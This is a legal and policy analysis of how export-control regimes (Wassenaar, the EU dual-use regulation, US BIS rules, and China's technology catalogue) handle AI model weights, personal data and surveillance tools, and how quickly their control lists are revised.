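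The comparison with object code is persuasive when a company sends weights to a customer who will only run them. It is less persuasive when a laboratory publishes them for study, since scientists often exchange data that no one can read unaided. Rozenshtein accepts that scientific data may be protected but answers that people mainly use weights to run models. He also allows for exceptions, for example if a restriction prevented people from using a model at all or someone posted weights as a protest against regulation.

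The case for treating personal datasets as speech is stronger in one sense, because a person can read a row and learn a fact from it. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing, and said there was a strong argument that such information is speech. That law singled out marketers, whereas a limit on selling data about soldiers' movements to a foreign government would serve national security and would not restrict domestic debate. A court might well uphold such a limit, but the government would have to defend it as a restriction on information.

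The Berman Amendment, in section 1702(b)(3) of title 50 of the US Code, stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and photographs. Section 4813(b) of ECRA also bars export controls on items that section 1702(b) protects, so the Harvard Law Review essay oversimplifies when it describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. It is uncertain how much this helps a developer, because the amendment doesn't protect materials controlled under parts of an older export statute. ECRA repealed that statute, and lawyers can dispute whether ECRA's controls now take the place of the older ones. The Justice Department, whose data rule rests on the emergency powers, reads "informational materials" as covering only expressive material, not functional data.

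The government can best answer all these arguments with that distinction, because it may regulate a file for what the file does even if the file also expresses something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted the program's function. Under this approach, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and may restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

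The reply works best for a model that can break into a computer network by itself, because the danger lies in what the software does. It works less well if officials fear that a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, because the danger then lies in what people learn from its answers. In either case, the government would have to show that its restriction achieves something. It could point to the months that defenders gain from restricting a closed model well ahead of its rivals, but it would struggle to explain what a ban on publishing an American open-weight model protects when a better Chinese one is free.

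## How do periodic list reviews add, change and remove such technologies?

Governments revise most control lists about once a year. The Wassenaar Arrangement usually changes its list first, and the EU, Britain and the United States then write those changes into their own law. In recent years they have also added items that Wassenaar's members could not agree on. China revises its own catalogue of restricted technologies at irregular intervals.

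### The Wassenaar year

Any of the 42 members can propose adding, rewording or deleting an entry. Technical specialists from the member states then review the proposals in the Experts Group and debate parameters and exclusions. The plenary makes the final decisions by consensus and normally meets once a year in December, according to NTI.

A single member can therefore block a proposal by withholding its agreement, and because the negotiations are confidential, it doesn't have to explain why in public. The consensus rule also protects entries already on the list. For example, the 2013 wording on intrusion software stayed in place until every member accepted a replacement in 2017.

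The yearly plenary does not always take place. Because of the pandemic, the Wassenaar Arrangement held none between 2019 and late 2022, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

After each plenary the chair publishes a short summary. The two most recent ones name these changes:

| Plenary | Added | Reworded | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for producing certain metal powders | Control systems for submersibles, directed-energy weapons, some chipmaking materials | None named |
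| December 2025 | None named | Lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes, ceramic composites | Certain temperature sensors; underwater vision and light systems |

Neither summary mentions a surveillance tool, an AI model or any kind of data. The cameras come closest, but the list classifies them as sensors, not as systems for watching people. The summaries give only examples of changes, so they could omit a small edit to a surveillance entry, but a new entry for face recognition or model weights would almost certainly have been mentioned. The next plenary was due in December 2026, and its outcome was not yet public at the start of that month.

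The Wassenaar Arrangement says it removed the sensors and lights in 2025 because they now have "no military significance". That test is sensible for a thermometer but awkward for surveillance tools, which can do great harm to journalists without being of much use to an army. A government could use the test to make a respectable case for deleting the entry for IMSI catchers, although every other member would have to agree to the deletion.

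### The Russian vetoes

Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists require consensus, so Russia, one of its 42 members, can block them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of a chapter in its 2026 yearbook, reports that a Russian veto prevented consensus on several additions. As a result, a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed there. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) also attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour since its invasion of Ukraine.

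The lawyer Jasper Helder writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" to the list since 2022. This is too strong if it means all additions, since the 2024 plenary adopted new controls while Russia was still a member. SIPRI's account that Russia blocked several items fits the record better. SIPRI also notes that the regimes still manage incremental updates and that nobody has seriously tried to dismantle them.

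The items that European governments later listed on their own were mostly quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and metal 3D printers. The EU's additions did not include surveillance tools or AI models. Russia's veto therefore probably doesn't explain why the Wassenaar list has no entry for face recognition or model weights. A member would first have to draft a proposal for either, and 40 others besides Russia would then have to support it.

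### How the EU updates Annex I

The EU's control list has more than 1,800 items. The European Commission amends it by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power that the European Parliament and the Council have lent it. The two institutions then normally have two months to object. The 2025 update went through these steps:

1. The Wassenaar plenary ended on 5 December 2024.
2. The Commission sent its documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June 2025 and consulted national officials a week later.
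3. It adopted the new list on 8 September.
4. It published the list on 14 November, after the period for objections, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* records.
5. The list took effect the next day.

The process took 345 days from the end of the plenary. The Commission took 277 of those days to adopt anything, so most of the delay came before the wait for objections.

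According to a European Commission report, there were seven delegated acts between September 2021 and December 2025. Six updated the list and were published 63 to 91 days after adoption. The other removed Russia from the destinations covered by general export authorisations, and the Commission adopted it on 3 May 2022 and published it the next day. The regulation has an urgent procedure for removing a destination but none for adding an item, so the EU cannot control a dangerous product as quickly.

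Parliament and the Council granted the power for five years from 9 September 2021. The Commission had to report on its use by 9 December 2025, nine months before that period was due to end. It dated the report 24 July 2026, more than seven months late, and asked for a tacit extension of another five years.

### Adding items without Wassenaar

The 2025 update was unusual because it included items that Wassenaar had never listed. The regulation lets the Commission amend Annex I only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes or in treaties. If Russia blocks an item at Wassenaar, the Commission would seem to have no commitment to follow.

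In a White Paper in January 2024, the Commission proposed EU-wide controls on items whose addition to multilateral control lists had been blocked, so that all 27 member states would have the same public controls at the same time. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. In its memorandum, the Commission treats these as commitments under the EU's dual-use regulation, even though the Arrangement had not yet added the items to its list.

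The legal argument is workable but open to challenge. If some members of a body make a commitment to one another that the body declined to adopt, it is not obvious that they have accepted it "as members". Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so it can't have accepted anything as a member. An exporter who lost a large sale because of one of the new entries might raise these points in court. However, the regulation refers to commitments, not to the Wassenaar list, and no EU government has an obvious reason to complain about a commitment it made itself.

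The new entries include 4A506, for quantum computers, and 4A507, for computers that contain certain listed chips, according to the machine-tool association AFM. The Commission used the method again in September 2026, when it announced further items that member states had committed to control, The Brussels Times reported. These two updates cover some of the hardware that AI developers need, but their published summaries list no AI models.

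In principle the EU could list model weights in the same way. Annex I includes the definitions of "software" and "technology", so the Commission could reword them to settle whether weights qualify. All 27 member states would have to commit to the control. This would avoid Russia's veto but give one to each member state, though their governments mostly agree. Ordinary personal data would be much harder to list, because the Commission may only list dual-use items. A delegated act that classed a table of phone locations as dual-use would stretch a power meant for technical updates, so Parliament and the Council would do better to amend the regulation.

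### National lists

A member state can act without waiting for the others. Article 9 of the regulation lets it prohibit exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a license for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The European Commission's *Information Note* (May 2026) recorded that 19 of the 27 states had taken measures under this article. Some, such as Denmark and the Czech Republic, reported only a general power to impose controls, while others reported actual lists.

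Germany's list includes a surveillance entry, 5A902, which controls monitoring centres for lawful interception that the EU list doesn't cover, and systems that retain call data. Call data means the numbers or internet addresses at each end of a call, its date and time, and where it came from. The entry excludes equipment for billing, for measuring service quality and for use at telephone companies. It also doesn't apply to exports to countries covered by a general EU authorisation.

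Controls on systems that store call records are about as close as a European list comes to covering personal data. A German company needs a licence to sell a foreign ministry a system that stores five years of a country's call records, but the records themselves are not on the list.

Article 10 lets other governments apply a country's national list case by case. Suppose a Portuguese company wants to export an interception system of a kind that Spain lists. Portugal has taken no Article 9 measures, but its authority can tell the company that it needs a licence because the system may be used in a way that threatens public security or human rights. If the authority doesn't, the company can export the system without a licence.

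In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of the national dual-use control lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's list covers high-performance chips and the Dutch list covers chipmaking equipment, according to *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026). Spain's list still covers surveillance and interception systems.

Spain also tried to control AI by name in May 2025, when an order in the official gazette put AI and associated technologies on the national list (BOE, 2025). A summary from AFM describes it as a control on AI with military applications. A year later the government shortened the list. Baker McKenzie's *Spain's Export Controls Regime* says that AI, quantum computing and advanced microchips had by then become part of the EU framework.

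This explanation makes sense for chips and quantum computers but is puzzling for AI, because the summaries of the 2025 EU update mention computers and chips but no AI software or models. Spain appears to have dropped its AI control without a European replacement, unless it regards control of the hardware as enough. The May 2026 order, in BOE (2026), was supposed to keep national controls where EU law had none yet. Either way, a Spanish company with a military AI product can't assume it can export freely, because the catch-all for military uses in embargoed countries still applies.

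### The 2026 evaluation

A change to the regulation itself would probably start with the Commission's current evaluation, which Article 26(4) requires and the White Paper had proposed starting early. A targeted consultation closed on 11 September 2026 and a public one on 15 October. The Commission also plans detailed interviews with some affected companies, according to PwC's *EU Commission*.

*European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, lists the Commission's questions about how the controls work across the EU, their effect on competitiveness and innovation, the burden on companies and authorities, and how well the regulation copes with technological developments. *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation*, from the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, adds the question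 of whether the regulation has helped to secure respect for fundamental rights.

AI would fit under technological developments, and surveillance under fundamental rights, but neither summary names them or electronic transfers as separate subjects, so much depends on what respondents raise. In May, before the consultation closed, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for stronger duties on exporters to investigate their customers and for more openness about what governments license.

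Electronic transfers already concern the officials who apply the law. The European Commission reports that national experts discussed how to handle intangible transfers and define "exporter" in 2024. Officials at a Spanish government briefing also discussed technology held in the cloud. Baker McKenzie expects further guidance, which would help companies determine whether, for example, storing an encrypted backup in Virginia counts as an export.

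### Emerging technology in US law

The United States has a procedure for technologies that are not yet on the control lists. Section 1758 of ECRA requires several departments to conduct a continuing review to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited this section under its other number, 4817, in his June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

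The public must have a chance to comment. Once the departments have identified a technology, Commerce sets the controls, which must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo. The government must also propose that the relevant international regime list the technology. If the regime hasn't done so after three years, officials can reconsider whether to keep the US-only control.

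BIS began in November 2018 with a request for comment on 14 broad categories of technology. These included artificial intelligence, with examples from computer vision to language processing, and advanced surveillance technology, such as faceprints and voiceprints. The request proposed no list entries and asked the public how to identify which parts of these fields mattered to national security.

BIS took more than five years to propose an entry for face recognition and more than six to list the weights of advanced AI models, and neither control is in force.

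In October 2020, BIS added two surveillance tools to the American list as emerging technologies: software for police monitoring centres and tools that copy data from locked phones. It was adopting entries that Wassenaar had agreed ten months before. The old multilateral route was much quicker here than the new American one, largely because the text already existed.

### The temporary class and the satellite software

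BIS can also list an item first and work out its permanent place later. It created the 0Y521 class for this in 2012. The Y stands for any of the five product letters, so temporary software entries have the code 0D521. Exporters need a licence to send these items anywhere but Canada, with very few exceptions.

A temporary entry lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the government has proposed the item to an international regime. After that, BIS can extend the entry only if the under secretary makes a special finding that national security or foreign policy requires it. If BIS neither renews an entry nor makes it permanent, the item returns to the residual class for unlisted products, which seldom need a licence.

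In January 2020 BIS used the class for a piece of AI. The entry covered software specially designed to train a "deep convolutional neural network", a type of model long used for images, to analyse satellite and aerial pictures. The software had to do all of the following:

- let the user mark objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
- adjust the examples so that differences of size, colour and rotation matter less;
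- train the network on them;
- use the trained network to find the same kind of object in other pictures.

An analyst could use such a program to mark a few hundred missile launchers and then search a whole province for more. The entry took effect on the day BIS published it, and BIS took comments afterward.

The entry was carefully drafted but very narrow. It covered the program that trains the network but not the labelled pictures, and it didn't mention the weights, so a company could have trained a launcher detector at home and exported only those. Naming a type of network also risked leaving out other designs. In October 2020, nine months later, Google researchers published a way to classify images with a transformer, which needs no convolutions. A developer who built the same tool around a transformer would have had a good argument that the entry didn't apply.

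BIS renewed the entry in January 2021. The renewal depended on a proposal to Wassenaar, which held no plenary in 2020 or 2021. Two ordinary renewals could extend the entry only to January 2023, and any further extension depended on the under secretary. The entry may no longer be in force, so an exporter of such software would have to check the current supplement to the Commerce Control List. Nothing like it appears in the Wassenaar summaries for 2024 and 2025.

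### China's catalogue

China restricts exports of know-how through a catalogue separate from its dual-use list. The commerce and science ministries publish the catalogue under the country's rules on trade in technology, and it classes technologies as prohibited or restricted. A company transferring a restricted technology must get a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations, and a licence after it signs the contract. The rules apply to sales, patent licences, investments and technical services.

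On 28 August 2020 the ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. Among other things, they restricted "personalised information push services based on data analysis" (the algorithms that choose what a user sees next), several speech technologies, and interfaces for talking to AI systems.

Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, and ByteDance was looking for an American buyer for the app. After the revision, it could not sell the app together with its recommendation algorithm unless Beijing agreed. The revision changed 53 entries, so the ministries can't have drafted all of it in three weeks, but they could easily have added a line on recommendation algorithms in that time.

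Unlike everything on the Wassenaar list, this entry has no parameters. It doesn't specify how many users the algorithm serves, how accurate it is or what it recommends, so a small shopping site's recommender seems to be restricted along with TikTok's. This leaves exporters with little certainty and gives officials wide discretion. The broad wording also avoids most problems of definition. Much of a recommender's value lies in what it has learned from its users, and the entry can plausibly cover trained weights as well as code, although it mentions neither.

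Later revisions changed little for AI. In December 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 but kept the one on recommendation algorithms. In July 2025 they added a technology for making battery materials. The July 2026 consultation with companies about controls on AI models, training data and chip designs could lead to a much larger change.

### How long a review takes and how fast models change

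The routes take very different amounts of time:

| Route | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, then the EU list | Changes agreed in December 2024 | 345 days after the plenary |
| EU list without Wassenaar | Commitment of 23 May 2025 | 176 days |
| US request for comment, then a temporary entry | Satellite-image software | About 14 months |
| British regulations | Laid before Parliament on 3 November 2026 | Due in force after 28 days |
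| US interim final rule | Rented computing, November 2026 | In force on publication |
| US letter to one company | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | In force on receipt |

These figures leave out the drafting, which can take years, and, for the Wassenaar route, the months before the plenary. The plenary could agree in December 2027 to a proposal from that March, and the change could reach the EU list in November 2028, 20 months after the government submitted it.

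By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones in early December 2026. If officials had started writing an entry for a closed model on the day of its release, the EU's two-month objection period would have used up most of that lead. By the end of the full Wassenaar cycle, an equally capable model would have been publicly available for well over a year. An annual multilateral review is therefore too slow for a threshold on the most capable models unless the entry adjusts itself, for instance by referring to the best model anyone can download.

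Other entries don't need quick reviews. The one for IMSI catchers dates from 2012 and still works because it describes what the device does to a phone. An entry for systems that search street cameras for a face would probably last too, whatever kind of network they used. Personal data changes even less. A phone's location will be as revealing in 2030 as it was in 2020, and the data bill from Wyden and Lummis required a review only every five years. More frequent meetings wouldn't make data easier to license, because the obstacle is the definition of an item.

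Acting quickly also gives BIS less chance to learn a control's effects before imposing it. BIS learned what the 2013 spyware entries would do to security research because it asked for comments before it acted. Under an interim final rule, it asks for comments afterwards, when companies have already cancelled contracts or stopped research. It doesn't ask for comments at all when it imposes a control by letter to one company.

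### Smaller groups

Since Wassenaar can't change its control lists without Russia's agreement, some governments have begun to agree on entries among themselves. In September 2024 BIS listed quantum computers, certain chipmaking equipment and metal printers, and let companies export them without an individual licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The EU followed with its "500 series", and Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reported that Britain planned matching controls.

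The method can produce good technical entries, even in a fast-moving field. Germany's national entry for quantum computers is based on what the machine can do, measured by its number of qubits (its basic units) and how often its operations go wrong. A computer with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is one in 10,000 or lower, whereas one with 2,000 qubits needs a licence whatever its error rate. Nobody has yet agreed on a similar scale for the dangerous abilities of AI models.

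Helder warns that separate national measures could leave the EU with a patchwork of controls. Besides the common list, the White Paper proposed a forum of senior officials to settle policy and a mechanism for coordinating new national lists. The Commission issued a recommendation on the second proposal in 2025. Coordination helps companies that export from more than one member state, but neither proposal binds a government that disagrees.

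An entry that 15 governments agree on in private also reaches fewer countries than one on the Arrangement's lists, which many countries outside the Arrangement use as a model. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), who heads the Arrangement's secretariat, calls the lists a "public good" and mentions regular talks with 45 partner countries. There may be no public record of how the 15 governments arrived at their entry.

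Whether a small group can control a product depends mainly on whether it includes the countries that make it. A few allied countries supply nearly all of the most advanced chipmaking machines, so a group made up of them loses nothing by leaving Russia out. To control spyware, the group would need Israel, which is outside Wassenaar but could join a new arrangement if its allies pressed it. To control open-weight models, it would need China, whose developers publish the best ones.

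Where a small group does include the suppliers, it could copy the best feature of the 0Y521 class, the expiry date. Governments could list a technology within weeks, take comments during the first year, and let the entry lapse unless they renewed it with reasons. This rule would have removed the American entry for model weights by January 2026, ten months before BIS deleted it. It would also have required officials to say publicly, a year after they chose 10^26 operations as the threshold, whether it still covered the right models.
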